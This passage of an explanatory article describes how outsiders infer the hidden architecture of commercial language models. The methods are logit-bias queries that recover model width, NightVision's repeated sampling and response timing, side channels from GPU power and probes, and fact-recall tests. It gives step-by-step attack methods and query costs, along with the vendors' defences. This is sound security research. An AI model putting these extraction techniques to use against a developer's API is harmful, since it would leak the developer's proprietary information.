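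The number of queries depends on how many prompts and how many tokens the customer needs. For a width of 4,096 she needs slightly more than 4,096 prompts. If she reconstructed all 100,000 logits for each prompt, at four per query, she would send about 102 million queries. But she can ignore most of the vocabulary. In the toy model, the logits of A, B and C alone are enough to show that the third prompt is a mixture of the first two. In the same way, slightly more than 4,096 tokens are enough here, which gives

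4,096 × 4,096 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.2 million queries

With a margin of 100 extra prompts and 100 extra tokens, the total is 4.4 million queries. She doesn't know the width, so she has to keep adding prompts and tokens until the width she measures stops rising. The number of queries grows with the square of the width, and a model with the largest GPT-3's width of 12,288 would take about 38 million.

Each query can be very short, with one token in the prompt and one in the answer, although GPT-3.5-turbo added seven tokens to every request. Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost further by making the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the text the model is continuing, so it works like a new prompt, and a single query yields logits for several prompts.

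### The widths of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models on sale on 1 January 2024. They chose these because they could not get advance permission for any other commercial models. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Width² ÷ 4 | Queries, upper bound in the paper | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 0.26 million | 2 million | $1 |
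| babbage | 2,048 | 1.05 million | 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 0.59 million | 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | | 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | | 40 million | $800 |

For the three published widths, the upper bounds are four to eight times the result of the simple calculation in the third column. By that calculation, a model with a width of 4,096 would need about a tenth of the 40 million queries given as the upper bound for the GPT-3.5-turbo models. Those 40 million queries would be enough for any width up to about 12,600, so the withheld width can't be worked out from the bound.

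The researchers published the first three widths because OpenAI had retired those models. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the width of the GPT-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted the data from the attack.

However, Carlini and eight of his 13 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals. (One co-author worked at OpenAI.) The secret number had therefore reached a rival laboratory through the API, for a few hundred dollars. The researchers still knew it after deleting the data, and OpenAI had told them it was correct. In effect, OpenAI had authorised some of a competitor's employees to know this one fact. It presumably accepted this in return for learning about the flaw from people who would report it.

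In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published a less certain figure for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimating its width at 4,096. They had discovered the same weakness independently, and between 1 and 19 February they collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from a newer version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

OpenAI's API made this harder by giving slightly different answers to identical queries. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Mixing answers from different copies would make the reconstructed logits wrong, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased instead of one. The gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities does not depend on the bias but differs from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy that answered. This leaves only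 three new logits per query, and the customer must also wait for the same copy to come up again. Finlayson and colleagues give a cost of under $1,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo in their summary, but their table lists about $2,700 for complete lists from an API that varies in this way.

Their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they chose 4,096 as their estimate of the width for two reasons. First, developers traditionally use powers of two for the width, and 4,096 is 2¹². Second, a faulty list of logits is not a mixture of the others, so each one adds a dimension that the model doesn't have. If 504 of the lists had been faulty, about one in twelve, a model with a width of 4,096 would have appeared to have a width of 4,600.

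The second reason is sound and supports their claim that the width is at most about 4,650. The first is weak, because neither babbage-002, with a width of 1,536, nor the largest GPT-3, with 12,288, has a width that is a power of two. Developers do usually choose a width that divides into equal blocks for the attention step, but many numbers allow that, including 4,608 (36 × 128), which falls within the measured range and would not require any lists to be faulty. Finlayson and colleagues had checked their method on open Pythia models, where the drop came at exactly the right place, but the widest of these was only 1,024.

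### Why the attack stops at one layer

The method works because the last step only multiplies and adds, which keeps the toy model's plane flat. The earlier layers also contain non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. If we do this to the logits in the toy table, prompt 3 gives 3, 0, 2, 4 and 0, which is no longer a mixture of the lists for prompts 1 and 2. Carlini and colleagues explain in their blog post that a single non-linear step breaks the attack, so they cannot learn a second layer.

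Earlier researchers had recovered complete networks despite such steps, but only small ones of a simpler kind. They also needed to feed in arbitrary numbers and read very precise outputs, whereas a language model's API accepts only tokens and returns rounded numbers.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer itself from ada for $4 and from babbage for $12. They estimated that doing the same for the two GPT-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try because they wanted to protect OpenAI's weights. If babbage has the 50,257-token vocabulary of OpenAI's earlier models, its last layer has about 103 million weights.

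Even for this layer, nobody can fully recover the original values from the model's answers. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every row of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged. Infinitely many tables would give the same answers, and the researchers proved that for transformers nobody can tell these tables apart, however many queries they make.

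They also learned which kind of normalisation ada and babbage use. Language models commonly use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden vector, which removes one dimension, and the model usually restores it by adding a fixed list of numbers. RMSNorm does not subtract the average. If an outsider subtracts the average list of logits from all the lists, the fixed numbers cancel out, and the count of dimensions falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. It fell by one for ada and babbage, which indicates that both use LayerNorm.

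None of this reveals the depth or the number of experts, which an outsider would also need to calculate the parameter count. How much the width helps depends on what else the developer has published. OpenAI's 2020 list of GPT-3 models includes only one with a width of 2,048, and it has 1.3 billion parameters. If babbage, which has the same width, belongs to that family, it almost certainly has 1.3 billion parameters too. OpenAI has published no such list for later models.

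Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about that many, and unusually wide or narrow models tend to perform worse. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, as it is in Mixtral, which has the same width. Their guess also depends on the width being 4,096, so it is much less certain than the width that Carlini and colleagues measured.

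### Defences and what they cost users

A developer can stop the attack by removing logit bias from the API, but customers have good uses for it. In OpenAI's example, a recipe site can use it to keep the word "pot" out of recipes for people who don't own one, or to make "microwave" come up more often. Researchers have used it to keep answers to a fixed format and to imitate the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead offer a list of banned tokens, which would still let the site exclude "pot" but not make "microwave" more frequent.

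A milder measure is to let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same request. The attack still works, but it takes more queries. A customer who sees only the chosen token can raise the bias on another token until the model switches to it. The bias needed for the switch equals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues found takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of a quarter of a query. For a width of 4,096, that raises the total from about 4 million queries to about 62 million.

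Removing log-probabilities has the same weakness as long as the API still offers logit bias. If the developer removes logit bias instead, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete lists of token probabilities, although other researchers published an attack on restricted APIs in 2026.

The developer could also add random noise to the logits. Enough noise would hide the drop in the singular values, but it would make the log-probabilities less useful to honest customers.

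The developer could also limit how many biased queries a customer may send for any one prompt, since the attack needs at least *h* logits for each. The limit would have to be independent of the model's real width, or customers could work out the width from it. Because an attacker can open several accounts, the developer would also have to record everyone's queries and compare them across accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Looking for suspicious patterns of queries raises similar problems, and attackers have often found ways around such filters.

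The developer could hide the model's width without changing the API by adding a non-linear step between two new layers near the end of the model. For this to work, the list of numbers passed between these layers would have to be longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary final layer at a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to other designs that avoid the weakness and perform well, but the developer would have to train a new model to use them.

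A developer can fake the width much more easily. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers. They kept the effect too small to change the model's predictions noticeably but large enough to look real in the singular values, so the model appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This trick would barely affect customers, but if developers adopted it, an outsider who found a clear drop in the singular values could no longer be sure that it marked the true width.

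Finlayson and colleagues thought developers should consider leaving the weakness in place, because customers can use it to check what they are paying for. Each model's logits lie on their own plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), which identifies the model. In a test with Pythia-70M, logits from one stage of training fitted the plane for that stage but not the planes for the stages just before and after. A customer who keeps a record of the plane can notice when the developer has quietly replaced the model, and a change in width would suggest that the new one is larger or smaller. Most of the defences would prevent customers from checking the model this way.

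### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They tested it in November and warned the affected companies in December. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company expanded access to log-probabilities on 15 December by adding them to the API for its chat models.

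The researchers gave the companies the customary 90 days' notice before publishing. Google changed its API at the end of that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic did not have to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

OpenAI's API still let a logit bias affect which token the model chose, but it now returned the log-probabilities from before the bias was applied. In the toy model, a customer who put a bias of 10 on E would still get E as the answer. But the list of likely tokens would show C and A with their ordinary values, so she couldn't use it to work out E's logit.

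OpenAI did not mention the change in its March changelog, and some customers discovered it when their software stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer explained that they had put a bias of 100 on certain tokens to make the API return log-probabilities for only those tokens. This is a sensible way to compare a few possible answers, but it no longer worked. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, pointed out that the API now returned the 20 most likely tokens instead of five, which helps if the answers being compared are all among the top 20.

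### The settings in 2026

OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models. OpenAI described it in July 2026 on a help page, with the same range of −100 to 100, but the example there uses the old GPT-3.5-turbo. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for its chat API, the company warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every setting. (A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.)

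Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the newer models. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer reported that they could get them from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, until those requests began to fail. The same requests still worked on GPT-5.1. Another user found that the GPT-5.4 models returned a log-probability only for the chosen token and gave an error when asked for the alternatives. These are individual reports, and the second user thought the behaviour was a bug that OpenAI should fix, so it may not be a deliberate policy.

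OpenAI lets customers switch reasoning off in the faster GPT-6.1 Terra but not in GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as performing nearly as well as its flagship, Astra. If OpenAI still provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, customers can't get them from Sol but may be able to get them from Terra.

The 2024 attack works as published only if an API returns log-probabilities for several tokens and calculates them after applying the customer's bias. OpenAI's API stopped meeting the second condition in March 2024 and apparently no longer meets the first for some newer models. Some other companies' APIs may still meet both, but customers can look up the width of any model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

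## Estimates from restricted APIs, response times and hardware signals

A customer can still estimate a closed model's width even if the API has no logit bias and returns a log-probability only for the token it chose. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe NightVision, an attack that does this and then uses the API's response time to estimate depth and parameter count. They tested it on open models they ran themselves, not on a commercial service. NightVision's estimates are less accurate and far more expensive than the exact widths researchers obtained in 2024.

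### Finding the width by repeated sampling

NightVision builds the same kind of table as the 2024 attack, with a row for each prompt, a column for each token and a log-probability in each cell. The number of independent rows again gives the model's width. But without logit bias, the customer can't choose which tokens she sees, so she has to send the same prompt repeatedly and record whichever token comes up.

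She can use a column only if she has seen its token under every prompt. Suppose prompt 1 in the toy model has produced A, B and C so far, and prompt 2 has produced B, C and E. Only B and C have a value in both rows. Ellis and colleagues call these shared tokens the common set. The common set must contain at least as many tokens as the model's width.

This takes a very large number of samples. Suppose there are 4,096 prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all equally likely. After *N* samples of each prompt, the expected size of the common set is

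100,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*)^4,096

After 460,000 samples of each prompt, each has produced about 99 per cent of the vocabulary, but almost certainly no token has appeared under all 4,096 prompts. It takes about 716,000 samples of each prompt, or 2.9 billion requests in total, for 4,096 tokens to appear under every prompt. For the largest GPT-3, with a width of 12,288 and 12,288 prompts, the same calculation gives about 10.7 billion requests.

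In practice, tokens are not equally likely, which makes the rare ones even harder to collect. Ellis and colleagues reduce this problem by raising the temperature, the number by which all the logits are divided before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the highest that most APIs allow, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 51, 31 and 19 per cent, compared with 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1.

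The choice of prompt matters more. Ellis and colleagues use strings of five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, because a model's predictions after nonsense are spread over many tokens. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68 per cent of the probability at the normal temperature and 14 per cent at the higher one. For a more predictable prompt, the top 100 accounted for 34 per cent at the higher temperature.

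The researchers used 20,000 prompts and sampled each one up to a million times. Many cells of the table were still empty, so they repeatedly deleted the row or column with the largest share of them until no empty cells remained. This removes the prompts with the most gaps, so it needs fewer samples than continuing until the tokens appear under every prompt.

The singular values in NightVision's tables shrink gradually, so the result is less clear than in the 2024 attack, where they dropped suddenly after the true width. The researchers' program finds the range in which the curve of these values bends, takes the sharpest bend within it and rounds up to a multiple of 128, since most developers choose such widths. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the range was 3,585 to 4,730. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, the range was 1,655 to 3,077 even after a million samples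 of each prompt, so the estimate was bound to be too low.

### Deriving the depth from response time

Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. In the attention block each token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples this part of the work. The work also grows in proportion to the width, and every layer repeats it. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues therefore assume that

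response time ≈ β × depth × prompt length² × width + α

Here β depends on the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. The researchers calculated both by timing models of known shape on prompts of many lengths, requesting only one output token each time. For a new model, they measure how quickly the response time rises with the square of the prompt length. Dividing that rate by the product of β and the estimated width gives the depth.

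The formula holds only for long prompts, because the rest of the work in each layer grows in proportion to prompt length and takes up most of the time when the prompt is short. By the researchers' rule, the two parts are equal for Llama-3.1-8B at about 16,000 tokens. Two of IBM's Granite models accept at most 4,096 tokens, and Ellis and colleagues blame this limit for their large errors on both.

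Timing gives only the product of depth and width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 should take as long as one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048. But the formula 12 × depth × width² gives 6.4 billion parameters for the first and 3.2 billion for the second, so the attack has to estimate the width first.

For the parameter count, the researchers use a formula suited to newer dense models. With their default values it is approximately

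parameters ≈ 13 × depth × width² + 2 × vocabulary size × width

The attention block has 2.5 × width² weights and the feed-forward block has three tables of 3.5 × width² each, for a total of 13 × width². The second term counts the embedding table and the last layer. With Llama-3.1-8B's true depth, width and vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which matches the published count. This match is expected because the researchers took the defaults from this model's proportions.

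An error in the width partly cancels out. The customer divides by the width to get the depth, so if her estimate of the width is 40 per cent too low, her depth is 67 per cent too high. The product depth × width² is then 40 per cent too low. If she had known the depth and made the same error in the width, the product would have been 64 per cent too low.

### How far off the estimates were

Ellis and colleagues used seven open models to develop the attack and 32 others to test it. The test models have from 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. Seven of the 32 are versions of two Granite designs, so the test covered fewer than 32 distinct designs.

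The width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average. They were exact for 4 of the 32 models and within 10 per cent for 12, but the worst were off by 49 to 64 per cent. For mixture-of-experts models the average error was only 9 per cent. The researchers suspect that routing tokens to a few experts makes the width easier to detect. However, all the mixture-of-experts models in the test have widths of 2,048 or less, and narrow models need a smaller common set. The leading commercial models are probably much wider, so the 9 per cent figure may not hold for them.

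For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count averaged about 53 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper gives different averages.

| | Width error | Depth error | Parameter count error | Models | Width used with the timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline results | 23% | about 53% | about 53% | All 32 for width, at least 3 billion parameters for the rest | True width |
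| Both phases together | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% | Larger models only | Estimated width |

The width error is larger in the second row because that row leaves out the small models, which are easier to measure with the same number of samples. The error in the parameter count is larger because it includes the width error. Neither reason accounts for the smaller depth error, which the paper doesn't explain. Two errors may have partly cancelled out, since a width estimate that is too low raises the depth estimate, which helps if timing alone would have made the depth estimate too low. The selection of models may also have differed, since the paper describes the larger models in one place as dense models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in another as a group running from a 4-billion-parameter dense model to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

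The 65 per cent figure is more relevant to an outsider, who doesn't know a closed model's true width. If she estimates 100 billion parameters and is off by 65 per cent, the true count is either 61 billion or 286 billion. Some individual estimates were much closer. Given the true width, they were off by 14 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 18 per cent for OLMo-3 7B. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were often off by more than 100 per cent.

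Even the 65 per cent may be too optimistic for a closed model. Ellis and colleagues assumed that they knew the exact size of the vocabulary, which matters little. But where they could, they also looked up the proportions of each test model's attention and feed-forward blocks instead of using the defaults. Those proportions matter a good deal, and outsiders can't look them up for a closed model.

The formula also has no term for the number of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. With these true values and the default proportions, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters, about a tenth of the model's total of 30.5 billion, though it happens to be close to the active count of 3.4 billion. For a closed mixture-of-experts model, an outsider who measured the width and depth perfectly would still have to guess the number of experts.

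### What the attack would cost

Ellis and colleagues needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens for each model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At $1 per million tokens, the median comes to

4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁶ × $1 = $400,000

The total cost rises in proportion to the price per token, so it would be $2 million for a model priced at $5 per million tokens. Almost all of these tokens are input, for which developers often charge less than for output. The researchers also counted an average of 31 tokens per request for a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's text. The system prompt makes up roughly three quarters of the total, so a discount for repeated text could reduce the cost considerably.

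Nearly all of the money goes on the width. The timing phase takes about 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price.

The researchers estimated that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the logit-bias attack. This comparison favours NightVision in two ways. They counted the cost of getting within 30 per cent of the true width, while the logit-bias attack usually gives the exact figure. They also used a slow version of the logit-bias attack, in which the customer sends one request for every token in the vocabulary. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, NightVision took about 33 times as many tokens as this slow version. It would take about 3,200 times as many as the faster version that Carlini and colleagues used on OpenAI's API.

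The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the money. At about 40 tokens each, the median budget pays for 10 billion requests, and a customer sending 1,000 every second would need 116 days. If the developer replaced the model during that time, the customer's table would mix log-probabilities from two models. Ellis and colleagues think that better prompts or a better method could reduce the total.

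The attack also needs the API to return log-probabilities and let the customer raise the temperature. It is unclear how well it would work on a reasoning model. Some of the Qwen models can reason before they answer, and the researchers switched this off so that the log-probabilities would come straight from the prompt and the timings would not include the reasoning text. A customer can't switch off reasoning in a model that always reasons, such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

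### Timing a commercial service

Response time is harder for a developer to conceal than log-probabilities, because every customer can measure it. An outsider could even skip the expensive phase and guess the width, because an error in the width causes an error of about the same proportion in the parameter count. A guess within a factor of two would give a parameter count within about a factor of two, for $10 worth of tokens. But this works only if the timing formula holds for the service and the outsider knows β.

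In the experiments, each model ran on a single chip and dealt with one request at a time. On a commercial service, several things would disturb the timing:

- **Several chips.** A large model doesn't fit on one chip. If a company splits the work across eight, the model may answer up to eight times as fast, and a customer who assumed one chip would calculate up to eight times too few layers.
- **Batching.** Servers process requests from several customers together, so the response time depends partly on how busy the service is.
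- **Caching.** A service can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text comes in again. Ellis and colleagues made their timing prompts by repeating a fixed passage, so on such a service the later requests could skip much of the work. A customer could avoid this by starting each prompt with different text.
- **Different attention.** The formula assumes that every layer compares all the tokens in the prompt. In the Qwen3.5 models some layers use a cheaper method, so these models needed a separate value of β.

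Averaging many measurements would remove some of the random variation in waiting times, but it can't correct a wrong value of β. Even in the laboratory, taking more measurements hardly improved the estimates for larger models.

Ellis and colleagues showed that they could transfer the method between two types of NVIDIA chip, the H200 and the A100, with an average error of about 50 per cent, much the same as on one type. They ran several models on both chips and calculated how much faster one was. Outsiders could calibrate a commercial service this way only if the service also ran other models whose widths they knew or could estimate. A cloud company that hosts open models alongside a closed one would be a suitable target if it runs them all on similar hardware. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the timing phase in varied serving environments or on mixture-of-experts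 deployments.

### Programs that share a chip with the model

Someone with closer access to the hardware can measure more than response time. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Cloud companies sometimes let several customers share one GPU, and one customer's program may be able to observe what the others are doing.

In 2020, Wei and colleagues demonstrated Leaky DNN, an attack in which one program spies on another that shares its GPU. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) explains that when two programs take turns on a GPU, the chip has to save the state of one before it loads the other. The resulting delays depend on what the other program was doing. From them, the spying program could infer the types, order and dimensions of a neural network's layers, which are the facts needed to calculate its parameter count.

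This attack has become much less practical. Wei and colleagues relied on performance counters, which record how a program uses the chip. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer NVIDIA GPUs often disable these counters or restrict them to administrators.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used power consumption and temperature instead, because an ordinary user can read both with NVIDIA's standard tools. The sensors measure the whole chip, so the readings include other customers' work even if the cloud company has split the GPU into virtual GPUs. In the researchers' first experiments, a transformer with more layers used noticeably more power.

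They then ran eight published language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A40. They read the sensors seven times a second for two minutes and made 100 such recordings of each model. They trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model family 89 per cent of the time on average, and about as often when other programs were running on the chip. Within a family, it always identified the right number of layers or attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block).

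These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the models belonged to one of the four families, Google's T5, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. The perfect score for the number of layers came from telling two Meta models apart. The network could only match a recording to a model in its training data, and it would have assigned an unfamiliar closed model to one of the four families.

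Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the weakness to NVIDIA, which replied that customers should turn off these readings for security-sensitive uses and that it was considering how much information it could safely expose.

### Probes on the hardware

An attacker with physical access to a machine can measure the signals between its chips. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) assumed that the attacker had attached probes to the connections between a GPU, its memory and the main processor. The attacker sees when the GPU reads or writes, at which address and how much, but not the data itself, so encrypting the data doesn't prevent the attack.

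A layer with larger tables reads more from memory, so the volume of memory traffic is a clue to the layer's size. But a GPU runs each layer as a series of small programs, sometimes more than ten, and similar programs appear in different types of layer, which makes the layers hard to identify. Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition that identifies an unclear word from the words around it. They trained it on thousands of randomly generated networks to learn which layers usually follow each other.

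They tested it on well-known image-recognition networks. The corrections needed to its list of layers ranged from 1.7 per cent of the true list's length, for VGG19, to 13.2 per cent, for NASNet. Its estimates of input and output size were up to 98 per cent accurate for most types of layer, but less accurate for fully connected layers, which make up a language model's feed-forward blocks. When the researchers fully reconstructed another network, ResNet18, they got nearly all the layers right, but more than one set of dimensions fitted the measurements.

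Hu and colleagues obtained these kinds of measurement from a profiler, an NVIDIA tool that reports what a program is doing, instead of attaching probes. Measurements from real probes would probably be noisier. When they added random noise of 30 per cent to the traffic volumes, the error on their random networks doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. The 2020 version of this work, *DeepSniffer* by Hu, Liang and colleagues, adds that an attacker could use electromagnetic signals instead of probes on the connections, but only for networks whose layers form a simple chain.

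In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues carried out a physical attack on a Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip for devices such as cameras. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, moved an electromagnetic probe across the chip to find where the signal was strongest, and recorded the signal there while the chip ran a neural network. They then worked out the network one layer at a time by running candidate layers on the same board and choosing the one whose signal best matched the recording.

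Working layer by layer keeps the search manageable. If each of 50 layers had 1,000 possible settings, the attacker would need 50,000 comparisons, whereas testing every complete network would take 1,000⁵⁰. This approach also lets the attacker identify a network that nobody has seen before, which methods trained on known models can't do. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91 per cent accuracy on image networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

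| Study | Access needed | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A program on the same GPU | About 3 billion parameters | Right family 89% of the time, from four known ones |
| Hu and colleagues | Probes inside the machine, simulated with a profiler | About 144 million parameters (VGG19) | 1.7 to 13.2% error in the list of layers |
| Kurian and colleagues | The opened device, and the ability to run other models on it | About 25 million parameters | 99.91% accuracy for layer settings |

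The most accurate result therefore comes from one of the smallest models, studied with the closest access. A model with a trillion parameters is 40,000 times as large as ResNet-50 and runs on many chips, so an attacker with a single probe would see only part of it. But language models are more regular than image networks because they repeat nearly identical layers, so someone who measured one layer and counted the repetitions would know most of the design.

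Recent hardware studies of language models have mostly tried to recover users' text rather than the model's size. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), a spying program on the same computer as a language model reconstructs text from traces left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how hardware signals reveal which experts an open DeepSeek model is using, and infers private information about the prompt from them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering prompts and answers from electromagnetic signals, which first requires recordings from a reference device. Signals that distinguish experts might also help an attacker count them in a closed model, which NightVision can't do, but *MoEcho* doesn't test this.

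### Who could get close enough

A customer who uses a closed model through its API can't carry out any of these hardware attacks. She can't choose which machine handles her request, run a program on it or read its sensors. To share a GPU with the model, she would have to rent part of the same chip, but a very large model would fill every chip it runs on. A terabyte of weights, for example, would not fit into the combined memory of 20 A40s. The company that runs the model also has good reason to keep other customers' programs off those chips.

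That leaves people who break into the servers and people who work on them. An intruder who can run programs on a server could record its power use, but could probably also read the configuration file, which lists the model's exact dimensions. A data centre technician could in principle place a probe over a chip, but removing the heat sink from a working server would be hard to explain. Counting the machines running the model would be easier.

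A side channel is more useful to someone with limited access, such as an employee of the hosting company who can see power and memory readings but can't open the model's files. This person might roughly estimate the model's total size without accessing anything confidential.

Devices that people can buy are the main exception. Hu and colleagues targeted them because an attacker who takes one apart learns the design of the model in all the others. The largest closed models run only on servers, but if a developer sold a device containing a smaller closed model, a buyer could study it for as long as they liked. American trade secret law would generally allow this as reverse engineering.

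## Estimates from what a model knows and what it costs to run

An outsider can also estimate a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, or from its speed and price. Both methods need far less access than measuring the model's width, since any customer can ask questions and read the price list. The estimates are rough. Researchers who scored the same questions in different ways have put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at anywhere from 1.5 to 10 trillion parameters.

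### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model can multiply two numbers by applying a general method, but it can't work out the year a small university opened. To answer correctly, it must have stored that year in its parameters during training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) bases a size estimate on this difference. If the university could have opened in any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512.

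For the capacity of a parameter, Li relies on two earlier experiments. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models store about 2 bits of fact per parameter, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6. A founding year would therefore take up between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. In general,

parameters ≥ bits of stored fact ÷ bits per parameter

Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

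This bound is not very informative unless the outsider can count a very large number of facts. Li's test has 1,400 questions. Even if every answer took 9 bits, the total would be 12,600 bits, which would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The estimate therefore also requires assuming that a model which knows these obscure facts knows a vast number of others that are equally obscure.

The assumption is reasonable for a model trained on a broad sample of the web. Models tend to learn the facts that appear often in their training text, and larger models also learn some of the rarer ones. A few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, so on a test that covers the whole range, each tenfold increase in size should add roughly the same number of right answers. But Li has published the 1,400 answers, so a developer could train a small model on them and make it appear much larger than it is.

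### Li's test

Li divided the questions into seven tiers of 200, from easy to very obscure. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It was little use for the hard ones, because about 82 per cent of its suggestions fell into the two easiest tiers however difficult Li asked it to make them. He took the harder questions from Wikidata and from records of computer scientists. For each scientist, the model being tested has to name a field of research and one paper, system, institution or colleague.

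Six models of increasing ability determined the tiers. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. This sorting inflates the six models' scores, so Li excludes the largest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from his main estimates.

He published the first version in April 2026 and a substantially revised one in July. In the revised version, a model's accuracy is its share of right answers, averaged over the tiers. Li plotted this against size for 93 open models, which have between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

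accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, meaning that differences in the logarithm of size account for 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line in the other direction:

parameters in billions = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

He checked this by leaving out one open model at a time, fitting the line to the other 92 and estimating the size of the missing one. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 3. His 90 per cent interval extends by a factor of 3.2 either way. Some errors were much larger. He estimated a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

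The check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Li excluded models that refused too many questions or that later training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size accounted for only 81.5 per cent of the variation. An outsider can't tell in advance whether a closed model is one of the exceptions.

Knowledge of obscure facts is still a better guide to a model's size than most of the tests developers use to advertise their models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, open models of a given size have improved by about 2 points a month because developers have found better ways to train them. A recent small model can therefore match an older large one. On Li's questions about obscure facts, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 30 models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size accounted for 52 per cent of the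 variation in scores on that test and 90 per cent on Li's.

For mixture-of-experts models, the test mainly reflects the total parameter count. Total size accounted for 67 per cent of the variation among these models, and active size for 41 per cent. That makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

### The July estimates for closed models

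| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.9 trillion | 0.3 to 2.9 trillion |
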